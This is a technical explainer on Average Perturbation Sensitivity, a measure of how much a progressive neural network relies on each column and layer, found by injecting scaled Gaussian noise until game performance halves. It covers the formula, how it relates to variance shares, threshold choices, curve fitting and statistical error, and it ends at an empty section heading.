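# Average Perturbation Sensitivity: Measuring How Much a Network Relies on Each Layer and Column by Adding Noise

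## The question the score answers and the networks it was made for

Average Perturbation Sensitivity (APS) measures how much a trained neural network relies on each of its parts. Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in *Progressive Neural Networks* (2016), which describes a network that learns one task after another and stores each task's solution in a separate block called a column. To find out which parts of the older columns a newly trained column was using, they added random noise to one layer of one column while the network played a video game, and measured how much noise it took to make the network play badly.

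### Activations, policies and noise

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the previous layer's outputs by a set of weights, adds up the products and a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed function to the total. The result is the unit's activation for a given input, and a layer's activations are the list, or vector, of these numbers. In the networks discussed here, the fixed function is usually the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs are good.

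Networks that process images usually begin with convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes one activation at each position. These activations form a feature map, with high values where the image matches the filter's pattern. A 3-by-3 filter moving one pixel at a time over a 5-by-5 image gives a 3-by-3 feature map. Each layer has several filters, and each filter produces its own map. In a fully connected layer, which usually comes later, every unit receives every activation from the previous layer.

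Rusu and colleagues studied networks trained by reinforcement learning. In the standard account, from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent chooses actions, an environment returns new observations, and the goal is to maximize the expected sum of rewards. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. Here the network is the policy. Its last layer gives a probability for each action the game allows, and the agent draws its next move from those probabilities.

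Gaussian noise consists of random numbers drawn from the bell-shaped normal distribution. When the distribution is centred on zero, the noise pushes activations up as often as down. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how strong it is. Precision is one divided by variance, so noise with a variance of 4 has a precision of 0.25. APS uses precision because it gives fragile parts high numbers. If very faint noise is enough to do the damage, its variance is small and its precision is large.

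### Columns, lateral connections and adapters

The usual way to reuse a trained network is fine-tuning, or continuing to train it on the new task. This often speeds up learning but overwrites weights that the old task needed. The result is called catastrophic forgetting, which *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) defines as new learning damaging useful abilities acquired earlier. The design of a progressive network makes this impossible.

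Training begins with a single column, a complete stack of layers from input to output, on task 1. Once that column has converged, the experimenter freezes it, so that no later training can change its weights. For task 2 a second column, with random starting weights, goes in beside the first. Each layer of the second column receives the activations of the layer below it in its own column. It also receives the activations of the layer below in column 1, through an extra set of trainable weights called lateral connections. A third column receives input from both earlier ones, and so on. In symbols, the activations of layer $i$ in column $k$ are

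$$h_i^{(k)} = f\Big(W h_{i-1}^{(k)} + \sum_{j<k} U_j\, h_{i-1}^{(j)}\Big)$$

where $f$ is the ReLU in all intermediate layers, $W$ holds the column's own weights, and $U_j$ holds the lateral weights from column $j$ to column $k$. Every layer of every column has its own $W$ and $U_j$, and the formula omits biases. The symbol $h_0$ stands for the network's input, which is the same game screen for every column, so lateral connections bring in learned features only from the second layer upward.

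The sum runs over earlier columns only, so nothing flows from a newer column to an older one. Column 1 therefore computes exactly what it computed before column 2 was added, and its performance on its own game is unchanged. Below, the source columns are those trained on earlier tasks, and the final column is the one trained on the task under test.

In practice Rusu and colleagues replaced the plain lateral weights with small networks that they called adapters:

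$$h_i^{(k)} = \sigma\Big(W h_{i-1}^{(k)} + U\,\sigma\big(V \alpha\, h_{i-1}^{(<k)}\big)\Big)$$

An adapter gathers the activations of all source columns at the layer below, written $h_{i-1}^{(<k)}$, and multiplies them by a learned number $\alpha$. The matrix $V$ then projects the result onto fewer dimensions, and the nonlinear function $\sigma$ is applied before the result enters the new column through the weights $U$. In convolutional layers, 1-by-1 filters do the projection by mixing the feature maps at each position. The projection limits how much the number of lateral weights grows as columns are added. The factor $\alpha$, which starts at 1, 0.1 or 0.01, adjusts for activations in different columns having very different scales. Larger activations don't make a column proportionally more important, because the weights that receive them can shrink to match, so a fair test with noise also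 has to account for these differences in scale.

In the Atari experiments, each column had three convolutional layers with 12 feature maps each and a fully connected layer of 256 units, followed by the outputs. A two-column network therefore has eight sites where an experimenter can inject noise, one for each layer in each column.

Meinert and colleagues point out drawbacks of the original architecture: the number of hidden units grows in proportion to the number of tasks, the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of tasks, and someone has to tell the network which task it faces so that the right column produces the output. *Progress & Compress* (2018) avoids the growth by keeping just two networks, an active column for the current task and a knowledge base that absorbs what the active column has learned. However, the knowledge base has to change each time, so old features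 no longer stay exactly as they were, and APS depends on that property most.

Progressive networks are still in use. Kushawaha, Swikir and Abu-Dakka (2026), in *LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts*, trained them on a sequence of twelve simulated robot tasks. Networks with the original kind of dense lateral connections succeeded 77.4% of the time on average and failed completely on two tasks, while separate networks trained from scratch averaged 90.3%. A version with slimmer lateral connections, each with a learned gate that could weaken it, reached 97.8%. Access to old features can evidently hurt as well as help, so it is useful to know which ones a network is using.

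### Why frozen columns make the question answerable

Rusu and colleagues measured transfer, the benefit of earlier learning, by comparing the area under a network's learning curve with the area for a single column trained only on the target game. This comparison can show that the source columns helped, but not whether the help came from early layers, which detect simple visual patterns, or from later ones, which are closer to the choice of action.

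Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) had earlier studied depth more directly in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*. They split the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet picture collection into two random halves and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first few layers of one network, froze them, and trained new layers on top to classify the other half. Layers one and two transferred almost perfectly, but performance dipped slightly at layer three and more clearly from layer four on. Part of the loss came from features being too specific to the first task, and part from separating neighbouring layers that had adapted to each other during training.

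This shows how well old features can work when a network has no others at that depth. In a progressive network, the final column has its own trainable layer beside every frozen one, and training can push the lateral weights towards zero if the old features don't help. If the trained network still depends on column 1 at some layer, it does so even though it had a trainable layer available there.

Results from fine-tuning are harder to interpret. When Yosinski and colleagues let the copied layers keep learning, the networks did 1.6% better on average than networks trained directly on the target classes, even after 450,000 further training steps. The networks had evidently kept something from the first task, but the same weights now held both the old features and the changes to them, so measuring accuracy could not separate their effects.

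More recent work has tried to recover the answer by comparing networks before and after fine-tuning. Turkoglu, Marsocci and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse or Relearn?*, measured how much of the dominant directions in a model's weight matrices survives fine-tuning, on a scale from 0 to 1. When classifying satellite pixels from their changes over time, four models reached similar accuracies, between 84% and 87%, even though the overlap with their original weights in one group of layers ranged from 0.12 to 0.44. *Tumor-aware augmentation with task-guided attention analysis improves rectal cancer segmentation* (2026) found that early layers stayed fairly close to their pretrained state while deeper ones changed more, and that the best-performing models had changed the most. These comparisons measure how much a layer has changed, but not whether the new task uses what stayed the same, since a feature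 can survive fine-tuning simply because the new task didn't require changing it.

A progressive network keeps its old features intact and separate from the new ones, so an experimenter can disturb the old features at one depth, leave the new ones at that depth alone, and measure how the score changes. Kushawaha and colleagues use a simpler method, adding up the size of the signal that each column contributes. When their robot learned to close a box, 53% of the total came from five skills learned earlier on the real robot, 27% from skills learned in simulation and 20% from the new column's own path. These sums are quick to compute, but a signal's size may not reflect how much it affects the final action. APS instead measures the effect on performance.

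### How noise travels between columns

Disturbing one site does not mean that only one connection carries the disturbance. Take a two-column network with four hidden layers and an output layer, and add noise to layer 1 of column 1. The output that matters is column 2's, and the noise can cross over to column 2 at four different points:

- It can cross at once, through the lateral connection into layer 2 of column 2, and then continue up that column.
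- It can pass into layer 2 of column 1 and cross into layer 3 of column 2.
- It can climb to layer 3 of column 1 and cross into layer 4 of column 2.
- It can climb all the way to layer 4 of column 1 and cross directly into column 2's output layer.

*Sim-to-Real Robot Learning from Pixels with Progressive Nets* (Rusu, Večerík and colleagues, 2016) describes the last of these connections between columns in a network that controls a robot arm. The second column's output layer takes input from each column's last hidden layer.

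In column 1, the number of routes to the output falls with depth. Noise in layer 2 has three routes, noise in layer 3 has two, and noise in layer 4 has one. Noise anywhere in column 2 has only one, straight up its own column, because no connections lead back to column 1. With a third column, the number rises quickly because noise from column 1 can also pass through column 2. Noise in layer 1 of column 1 then has ten routes to the final output.

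High sensitivity at an early layer of a source column means that the task depends on what that layer computes, directly or through later layers of the same column. It does not mean that the final column takes its input from that layer. Suppose that training had set every lateral weight leaving layer 1 of column 1 to zero, and that column 2 used only the features in layer 3 of column 1. Noise in layer 1 would still ruin the play, because layer 3 is computed from it. The effects of the different routes also cannot simply be added up. The same noise arrives by several routes at once, so its effects may reinforce or partly cancel each other, and a ReLU blocks small disturbances wherever its total input is well below zero.

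Noise also affects the two columns differently. Adding it to a layer of column 1 corrupts that layer and the later layers in the column. Noise added to column 2 doesn't affect column 1, which still supplies intact features to every later layer of column 2.

### The games

Rusu and colleagues wanted tasks where they could be fairly sure that something would transfer, so they altered the Atari game Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. Some versions have a black or a white background. Others flip the picture horizontally, vertically or both ways, and the Zoom version shrinks it to 75% of its size and shifts it. The Noisy version adds a fixed pattern of Gaussian noise to the screen, unrelated to the noise that APS adds inside the network. The first column learned ordinary Pong, Noisy or the horizontally flipped game, and the second column learned one of the other versions.

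A harder set used different Atari games, with Pong, River Raid and Seaquest as sources and twelve randomly selected games, including Boxing, Gopher and Alien, as targets. Some of these pairs have no obvious overlap. A third set used three-dimensional mazes. The published APS results cover only the Pong variants because the noise test was too slow to run at scale. For the Atari games, Rusu and colleagues used a faster estimate based on gradients.

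### The idea of the score

Suppose a network's first column learned ordinary Pong and its second learned the Noisy version. While the network plays the Noisy game, APS adds noise to the second convolutional layer of column 1 and increases it until the game score drops by half. It then removes that noise and does the same to the same layer of column 2. If column 1 needs much less noise than column 2, the network's play depends more on the old features at that depth than on the new ones. APS turns this comparison into shares that add up to one across the columns. Repeating the test at each layer shows where the network relies on earlier learning and where it relies on what it learned for the new game.

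## How the score is calculated

Rusu and colleagues describe the calculation in Appendix A of their paper. It starts with a trained progressive network and a target game, and tests one site at a time. For each site, the experimenter takes these steps:

1. Let the network play the target game undisturbed. Record its average score and the variance of the activations in the chosen layer.
2. Add Gaussian noise to those activations after the ReLU, with new random numbers on every forward pass (each time the network processes a screen and chooses an action).
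3. Set the variance of the noise on each unit to a multiple, $\sigma^2$, of that unit's own variance. In a convolutional layer, use the variance of each feature map instead.
4. Play 10 episodes, or complete games, and average the score.
5. Raise $\sigma^2$ until the average score has fallen by half. This value is the critical noise level.
6. Take its inverse, $\Lambda = 1/\sigma^2$. This is the site's critical precision.

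After repeating this for the same layer in every column, the experimenter divides each critical precision by their sum:

$$\text{APS}(i,k) = \frac{\Lambda_i^{(k)}}{\sum_j \Lambda_i^{(j)}}$$

Here $i$ is the layer, $k$ is the column whose share we are calculating, and $j$ runs over all columns, including the final one. Rusu and colleagues interpret each share as the column's "responsibility" for performance at that layer.

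The method needs no gradients or retraining, but the network has to play many games. Testing two columns of four layers each, with ten noise levels per layer and ten episodes per level, takes 800 complete games. Locating the halfway point also takes care, because an average over ten episodes is a rough estimate.

### Where the noise enters

The experimenter draws new noise on every forward pass, so the result averages over many different disturbances within a single game. If the experimenter kept one set of random numbers for the whole game, the layer would have a constant offset, and the result would depend on which offset came up. In these experiments the agent repeated each chosen action for four frames, so each draw affected four frames of play.

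It also matters that the noise is added after the ReLU, because the ReLU would otherwise block nearly all of it in units whose total input is well below zero. Instead, the next layer receives the full noise even from these units. Half the time, the noise makes their output negative, which the ReLU alone never does.

Maksimov, Moskvitin and Semenova (2026), in *Internal noise in deep neural networks*, compared the two placements in networks that recognise handwritten digits. Their units used the sigmoid function, which flattens towards 0 and 1. Accuracy was consistently higher when the noise was added before the function than after it, because the function filtered out part of the noise. Critical noise levels from the two placements are therefore not comparable, and anyone repeating the APS procedure should use only one placement.

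Maksimov and colleagues also tried multiplicative noise, which scales with the activation's current value. In a network with one hidden layer and about 94% accuracy, the strongest noise they tested after the activation function cut accuracy to 31.6% when additive and to 47.8% when multiplicative. APS uses additive noise. A unit's variance over many screens sets the strength of its noise, which stays the same from screen to screen, so a unit that is silent on one screen still receives noise. Only a unit that outputs the same number on every screen receives none, because its variance is zero. Such a unit acts like a bias in the next layer, and APS does not test whether the network relies on it.

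The appendix does not specify which screens the variances come from. Undisturbed play on the target game is the sensible choice, because the score should measure what the network uses on the game it is playing now. A unit in column 1 that responds to bright areas may vary a lot on ordinary Pong and very little on the version with a white background. Measuring the variances during the noisy games would also make the unit of measurement shift as the noise increased, because bad play leads to unusual screens, which change the activations.

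### Why the noise has to follow the activations' scale

A ReLU has the property that multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. An experimenter can therefore multiply all the weights and biases leading into a layer by 10, which makes its activations ten times larger, and divide all the weights leading out of it by 10. The two changes cancel:

$$\frac{W_2}{10}\,\text{ReLU}\big(10\,(W_1x + b_1)\big) = W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1x + b_1)$$

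In a progressive network, the weights leading out of a layer of column 1 include the lateral ones, so those need dividing too. The network then computes exactly what it did before. Terin (2026) checked this in *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks* by applying 200 random rescalings to a small trained ReLU network. The average change in the output never exceeded about $10^{-17}$, which is rounding error. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) explain in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey of such equivalences, that the same holds for any pair of neighbouring layers in a deeper network.

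Unscaled noise gives different results for these identical networks. Suppose that a layer's activations have a variance of 1, and that noise with a variance of 0.25 halves the score. The rescaling raises the activations' variance to 100. The outgoing weights are now ten times smaller, so they reduce the variance of any noise passing through them 100-fold, and it takes noise with a variance of 25 to halve the score. The inverse variance of the noise has dropped from 4 to 0.04. If the same layer in the other column has an inverse variance of 4, the first column's share falls from 0.50 to 0.01, although the network plays exactly as before.

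Scaling the noise removes the problem. The critical multiple is 0.25 in both cases, since 0.25 times 1 is 0.25 and 0.25 times 100 is 25.

Terin points out that gradient descent can drift towards large activations with small outgoing weights, or the reverse, without changing what the network computes. This is one way columns can come to differ in scale.

Networks can also resist noise by increasing the scale of their activations. In *Walking Noise*, Borras, Klein and Fröning (2022) trained image classifiers while adding unscaled noise to one layer at a time. Some of the networks used batch normalization, a step that brings activations back to a standard mean and variance. At about the noise level that halved accuracy, the average weights in these networks' five trainable layers were 13 to 51 times as large as in networks whose weights were limited to between −1 and 1. The larger weights produced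 larger activations, so the noise had less effect. Because unscaled noise does not grow with the activations, as scaled noise would, a test that used it would make the network appear to rely less on the layer.

*APEX* (Ren, Luo and Li, 2026) uses a similar test without the scaling. It adds noise of the same standard deviation after every activation in an image classifier and looks for the "escape noise", the smallest amount at which the classifier predicts its original class in no more than half of the repeated runs. Rescaling a layer could change a network's escape noise without changing its predictions without noise. This matters less when ranking images within one network, because the layer scales are the same for every image, than when comparing networks. *APEX* compares networks to show that escape noise falls as the proportion of randomly labelled training images rises.

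#### One variance for each unit or feature map

Each unit can be rescaled by its own factor, so a single variance for the whole layer would not be enough. For example, two units contribute equally to the next layer if one has a standard deviation of 10 and an outgoing weight of 0.1, and the other has a standard deviation of 1 and an outgoing weight of 1. If both receive noise with the same variance, the second unit passes on 100 times as much noise variance as the first. If the noise variance is proportional to each unit's own variance, both pass on the same amount.

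All positions in a convolutional feature map share one filter, so they can only be rescaled together. Rusu and colleagues therefore use one variance per feature map in convolutional layers and one per unit in the fully connected layer.

The cancellation is exact for the ReLU and some related functions, such as the leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative inputs instead of removing them. It fails for tanh, for which Zhao and colleagues list only a change of sign, and for GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. *Flat oceans* (Lanzillotta and Hofmann, 2026) shows that GELU approaches straight lines only at inputs far from zero. In a GELU network, scaling the noise is still a reasonable way to put layers in common units, but it no longer corrects for an exact equivalence between networks.

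### What σ² has to mean

The appendix defines $\Lambda$ as "the precision of the noise injected" at the level that halves performance. Read literally, this could mean the inverse of the noise's absolute variance. The formula only works as intended if $\sigma^2$ is the multiplier. Written out for unit $m$, the disturbed activation is

$$\tilde h_m = h_m + \sigma\, s_m\, \varepsilon_m$$

where $h_m$ is the original activation, $s_m$ is its standard deviation during undisturbed play, and $\varepsilon_m$ is a fresh random number with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The absolute variance of the noise on this unit is $\sigma^2 s_m^2$.

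There are two reasons for this reading. First, the absolute variance differs from unit to unit, so a layer has no single absolute variance to put into the formula, whereas all its units share the same $\sigma^2$. Second, if the experimenter scaled the noise correctly but computed $\Lambda$ from an absolute variance, such as the layer average, $\Lambda$ would depend on the arbitrary scale of the activations. In the example above, the layer with the enlarged activations would again have a precision of 0.04 instead of 4.

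With $\sigma^2$ as the multiplier, a critical noise level of 1 means that the score halves when the noise has the same variance as the signal. At 0.25, the noise has half the signal's standard deviation, and at 4 it has twice that of the signal.

### What a share means in a linear model

The formula doesn't explain why a share of inverse variances should represent a share of responsibility. The simplest possible network makes the reason clear. Let the output be

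$$y = a_1x_1 + a_2x_2$$

where $x_1$ is the activation from column 1, $x_2$ is the activation from column 2, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are fixed weights. The variances of the two activations are $v_1$ and $v_2$, and the activations are uncorrelated.

Adding noise to $x_1$ with variance $\sigma^2 v_1$ gives the output an error with variance $a_1^2\sigma^2 v_1$. Suppose that performance depends only on the size of this error and halves when its variance reaches some value $D$. The critical noise level for column 1 is then

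$$\sigma_1^2 = \frac{D}{a_1^2v_1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Lambda_1 = \frac{a_1^2v_1}{D}$$

The same steps for column 2 give $\Lambda_2 = a_2^2v_2/D$. Dividing by the sum removes $D$:

$$\text{APS}_1 = \frac{a_1^2v_1}{a_1^2v_1 + a_2^2v_2}$$

The denominator is the variance of $y$ without noise, because the variances of uncorrelated terms add. The numerator is the part of that variance from column 1. In this case, each column's APS is exactly its share of the output's variance.

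This quantity is well known in sensitivity analysis, the study of how uncertainty in a model's inputs affects its output. *Quantile based global sensitivity measures* (Kucherenko and Song, 2016) gives the same expression for the Sobol' index of an input to a linear model with independent, normally distributed inputs. The Sobol' index is the share of the output's ordinary variation that an input accounts for. APS arrives at the same number by adding extra variation and measuring how much the system tolerates.

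With $a_1 = 2$, $a_2 = 1$ and equal variances, the critical precisions are in the ratio 4 to 1, so the shares are 0.8 and 0.2. These shares divide up the output's variance. If the activation variances are 1, the two contributions have variances of 4 and 1, which add up to the output's variance of 5. If the formula used $1/\sigma$ instead of $1/\sigma^2$, the ratio would be 2 to 1 and the shares 0.67 and 0.33. Those shares would also add up to one, but they wouldn't divide up the output's variation, because the contributions' standard deviations, 2 and 1, don't add up to the output's standard deviation of about 2.24.

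#### Layers with many units

The derivation extends to layers with many units. If the experimenter adds independent noise to all the units of a linear layer, the variances of the resulting errors add up, so the layer's critical precision is the sum of the precisions its units would have if tested one by one. For example, three units with precisions of 3, 1 and 0 give a layer with a precision of 4. Rusu and colleagues tested whole layers, but note that the same method could test single feature maps. In a real network, the maps' precisions need not add up to the layer's, because later layers are nonlinear and noise in one map can change how much noise in another matters.

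#### Where the interpretation breaks down

The result depends on the activations being uncorrelated. Both columns of a progressive network see the same screen, so this is unlikely to be exactly true. When inputs are correlated, the variance of a linear model's output contains extra terms that belong to pairs of inputs, as *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (2018) sets out for a model with three inputs. For the two columns here, the variance becomes

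$$\text{Var}(y) = a_1^2v_1 + a_2^2v_2 + 2a_1a_2\,\text{Cov}(x_1,x_2)$$

With weights of 2 and 1, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between the columns, the output's variance is 7. Column 1 contributes 4, column 2 contributes 1, and the remaining 2 come from the columns varying together. APS still gives 0.8 and 0.2 because the experimenter adds independent noise to one column at a time, which leaves out the joint part. These scores are therefore no longer shares of the output's total variance.

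The assumption about performance also matters, because a game score depends on a long series of decisions, and a small error in the output may not change any of them. Noise strong enough to halve the score may also switch ReLUs on or off, and then the output error no longer grows in proportion to the noise. The linear case explains why the formula uses variances, but in a trained network, APS is best read as a comparison of how much noise each column can tolerate.

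### A worked example

The example below uses invented numbers for a network with two columns. Column 1 learned an earlier game, and column 2 learned the game under test. Each column has two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. For each of the six layers, the experimenter has found the amount of noise that halves the game score and recorded its standard deviation as a multiple of the activations' standard deviation.

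| Layer | Critical standard deviation σ, column 1 | Critical standard deviation σ, column 2 | Λ, column 1 | Λ, column 2 | APS, column 1 | APS, column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.00 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Convolutional 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fully connected | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 6.25 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

In the first convolutional layer, column 1 has a critical noise level of 0.25 (0.5 squared), and its precision is the inverse, 4. Column 2 has a critical noise level of 4 (2.0 squared) and a precision of 0.25. The precisions sum to 4.25, so column 1's share is 4/4.25, or 0.94. The same calculation for the fully connected layer gives precisions of 0.25 and 6.25, which sum to 6.5.

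Squaring makes the differences larger. In the first layer, column 2 tolerates noise with four times the standard deviation that column 1 does, so column 1's precision is 16 times column 2's.

In this example, the network depends mostly on old features in its first layer and on new ones in its last. That would make sense if the two games looked alike but had to be played differently. The share of 0.94 means that column 1's critical precision makes up 94% of the first layer's total. It doesn't measure how much of the layer's computation column 1 does, or how far the score would fall without it.

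If the network ignored a column completely, no amount of noise there would halve the score, so the column's critical precision and its share would both be zero. If noise could not halve the score in any column, the formula would divide zero by zero and APS would be undefined at that layer.

### Comparing columns and comparing layers

APS compares columns within a layer, so it does not show how much the network depends on that layer overall. In the example, both columns have a share of 0.50 in the second convolutional layer, where each can tolerate noise as strong as its own signal before the score halves. If both could tolerate noise ten times as strong, their precisions would fall from 1 to 0.01. If they could tolerate only a tenth as much, their precisions would rise to 100. The shares would be 0.50 in either case, because dividing each precision by their sum cancels any factor they share,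 including how fragile the layer is as a whole.

Shares from different layers can't be compared directly either, because each share only measures a column relative to the other column in the same layer. Column 1 has a share of 0.94 in the first layer and column 2 has a share of 0.96 in the last, but this doesn't show that the last layer of column 2 matters more than the first layer of column 1.

In a network with one column, the sum has a single term, so APS is $\Lambda/\Lambda = 1$ at every layer, however sensitive the layer is to noise. APS is therefore uninformative for most neural networks, which consist of a single stack of layers. Ranking the layers of such a network requires the undivided critical precision $\Lambda$, although comparing $\Lambda$ between layers has its own problems.

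The meaning of a share also depends on the number of columns. An equal share is 0.50 with two columns and 0.33 with three, so 0.40 is below an equal share in a two-column network but above it in a three-column one. If the example network had a third column with a precision of 4 in the first layer, column 1's share would be 4/8.25, or 0.48, instead of 0.94, even if its sensitivity to noise were unchanged. Publishing the critical precisions with the shares lets readers see whether a column's own sensitivity has changed or only the total.

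## Finding the noise level that halves performance

Experimenters must estimate the critical noise level from game scores, which vary even when the noise level stays the same. Rusu and colleagues plotted score against noise level for each column and took the noise level at which the curve crossed a threshold score. The estimate depends on how the experimenter defines "half", which noise levels they test and how many games they run.

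### Half of what?

Rusu and colleagues write only of a "50% drop in performance" and don't specify whether they mean half the noise-free score or the midpoint between that score and the worst possible one. The two can differ widely in Pong, where the first side to reach 21 points wins and a game's score is the agent's points minus its opponent's, so it runs from −21 to 21. If a network scores 20 without noise, half its score is 10, a comfortable 21–11 win, but the midpoint is −0.5, an almost even match.

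Halving the raw score is flawed because the result depends on where the scale puts its zero. Half of a Pong score of 20 is 10. If Pong counted from 0 to 42 instead, the same network would score 41, and half of that would be 20.5, or −0.5 on the usual scale. The rule also fails for negative scores. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) trained one agent that averaged −5.5, and half of that is −2.75, which is better play. The midpoint between the clean score (the score without noise) and a fixed floor avoids both problems.

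The same ambiguity affects classifiers. If a network identifies 90% of images correctly and there are ten classes, half its accuracy is 45%, but the midpoint between its accuracy and the 10% expected from guessing is 50%. Borras and colleagues describe their threshold as half the maximum accuracy, but their formula gives the midpoint. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (Klein, 2025) also defines the threshold as the midpoint.

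Random play is usually a better floor than the worst possible score, because noise that wipes out all useful information leaves a network acting at random. The choice hardly matters in Pong, where random play averages about −20.7 and the worst possible score is −21. It matters more in the Atari game Boxing, where scores run from −100 to 100 and random play averages about 0. For a network that scores 90, the midpoint is 45 if the floor is random play and −5 if it is the worst possible score, and noise might never lower the network's score to −5.

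The choice can change the shares as well as the critical noise levels. Suppose that noise with σ = 0.5, half the activations' standard deviation, lowers the Pong score to −0.5 when added to either column. If a score of −0.5 defines the critical noise level, the precisions are equal and each column's APS is 0.50. Suppose also that column 2 is more sensitive to weak noise, so that the score falls to 10 at σ = 0.4 for column 1 and at σ = 0.3 for column 2. If half the raw score defines the critical level instead, the precisions are 6.25 and 11.1, and column 1's share falls to 0.36.

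#### One threshold for all columns

Pharmacologists face the same problem when they look for the dose of a drug that halves a response. *A design approach for bitopic kinase inhibitors* distinguishes the IC50, the dose at which the response falls to 50% of its level without the drug, from the EC50, the dose halfway between the top and bottom of the fitted curve. The two differ when the curve levels off before the response reaches zero. *Integrating heterogeneous drug sensitivity data from cancer pharmacogenomic studies* describes drugs that stop cancer cells from growing without killing all of them, so even a high dose never has the full effect. Curves that allowed for this fitted the data better, with a median residual error of 7.0, compared with 9.2 for curves that did not.

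APS should use the same target score for every column in a layer, not a separate halfway point for each curve. Suppose the strongest noise lowers the score from 20 to 18 in column 1 and from 20 to −21 in column 2. The separate halfway points would be 19 and −0.5, and the two columns could receive equal shares even though column 2 matters far more.

### Sweeping the noise and fitting a curve

Sensible noise levels can span a wide range, so they are best spaced by a constant factor. Eight values of σ that double each time, from 0.0625 to 8, cover critical precisions from 256 down to about 0.016. The experimenter can then add levels close to where performance falls to half.

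The simplest estimate is the tested level whose average score is closest to the threshold, but this uses only one point and can't fall between levels. Borras and colleagues instead fit a logistic curve, which starts high, falls through a steep middle section and levels off:

$$F(\sigma) = a_{\min} + \frac{a_{\max}-a_{\min}}{1+e^{(\sigma-\mu)/s}}$$

Here $a_{\max}$ is the highest accuracy, $a_{\min}$ is the lowest, and $s$ sets how gradually accuracy falls. At $\sigma = \mu$ the exponential equals 1, so $F$ is midway between $a_{\max}$ and $a_{\min}$. Borras and colleagues call $\mu$ the midpoint noise level. Because $\mu$ is a standard deviation, the corresponding critical precision is $1/\mu^2$, provided that $\sigma$ is in units of the activations' standard deviation.

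The fitted curve minimises the sum of squared distances to the measured points, with each distance first divided by that point's uncertainty so that more reliable points count for more. The fit also gives an error estimate for $\mu$. Wang, Borras and colleagues (2025), in *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations*, note that the fitted value is steadier than the nearest data point because it uses all the data. They repeated each measurement on ten networks with different starting weights. For two of their image classifiers, the midpoints were 0.154 and 0.495, with fit errors of 0.5% and 0.2%.

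This curve has a drawback for APS. It only approaches $a_{\max}$ as σ falls far below $\mu$, and σ can't go below zero. With $\mu = 0.5$ and $s = 0.2$, it has already lost about 8% of its range at zero noise. The log-logistic curve, which pharmacologists commonly fit to drug doses, avoids this:

$$S(\sigma) = S_{\text{floor}} + \frac{S_0 - S_{\text{floor}}}{1+(\sigma/\mu)^h}$$

The curve starts exactly at the clean score $S_0$ and reaches its midpoint at $\sigma = \mu$. A larger $h$ makes the fall steeper. The experimenter can measure $S_0$ and the floor separately and use the same values for every column, which leaves only $\mu$ and $h$ to fit.

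Interpolation is an alternative that doesn't assume a particular shape for the curve. *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to find how many training episodes an algorithm needs to bring its error below 0.1. It refines the grid near the crossing, then draws a straight line between the two neighbouring points, with both axes on logarithmic scales. For APS, only σ should be on a logarithmic scale, because game scores can be negative.

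### How many games?

The error in the critical noise level depends on how much scores vary from game to game and how steeply the curve falls:

$$\text{error in } \sigma \approx \frac{\text{standard deviation of game scores}}{\sqrt{\text{number of games}}\times\text{slope}}$$

Suppose the clean score is 20 and falls linearly to the threshold of 10 at σ = 0.5, a slope of 20 points per unit of σ. If single games have a standard deviation of 6 points, the average of ten games has a standard error of 6/√10, or about 1.9 points. Dividing this by the slope gives an error of 0.095 in the estimated σ, which is 19% of 0.5.

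The formula for APS makes this worse. Precision is the inverse square of σ, so a 19% error in σ becomes an error of about 38% in $\Lambda$. For two columns with independent relative errors $r_1$ and $r_2$ in their precisions, the error in APS is approximately

$$\text{APS}\,(1-\text{APS})\sqrt{r_1^2+r_2^2}$$

With a share of 0.50 and errors of 38% in both precisions, the result is 0.25 × 0.54, or about 0.13.

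| Games near the crossing, per column | Error in average score | Error in σ = 0.5 | Error in Λ | Error in an APS of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 points | 0.095 (19%) | 38% | ±0.13 |
| 30 | 1.1 points | 0.055 (11%) | 22% | ±0.08 |
| 100 | 0.6 points | 0.030 (6%) | 12% | ±0.04 |
| 400 | 0.3 points | 0.015 (3%) | 6% | ±0.02 |

These are single standard errors. A 95% interval extends about twice as far on each side, so with ten games a measured share of 0.50 is compatible with true shares from about 0.24 to 0.76. Ten games are enough to show that one column dominates a layer, but not to tell which of two similar columns the network relies on more. The standard error is smaller for lopsided shares. With the same 38% errors, it is only 0.03 for a share of 0.94.

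The assumed spread of 6 points is modest. Lu and colleagues tested each of their Pong agents over 20 games. The standard deviation of the scores was between 0.6 and 3.3 points for their five main agents, but between 7.8 and 12.6 for three weaker ones, whose average scores were between −9.6 and −13.3. A mediocre player's scores vary more because it can win some games and lose others badly, whereas a strong player wins nearly every rally. APS depends most on precise scores in this middle range. With a spread of 12.6 points and the same slope, ten games would give an error of 40% in σ.

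Setting the threshold at the midpoint, −0.5, makes the curve steeper in this example because the score has to fall 20.5 points, instead of 10, by the time σ reaches 0.5. The slope doubles to 41 points per unit of σ, but if the spread also doubles, to 12 points, the error returns to about 0.093.

The clean score also has an error, but it matters less because good players are consistent and because the same error moves the threshold for both columns in the same direction.

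#### Recent guidance on reporting uncertainty

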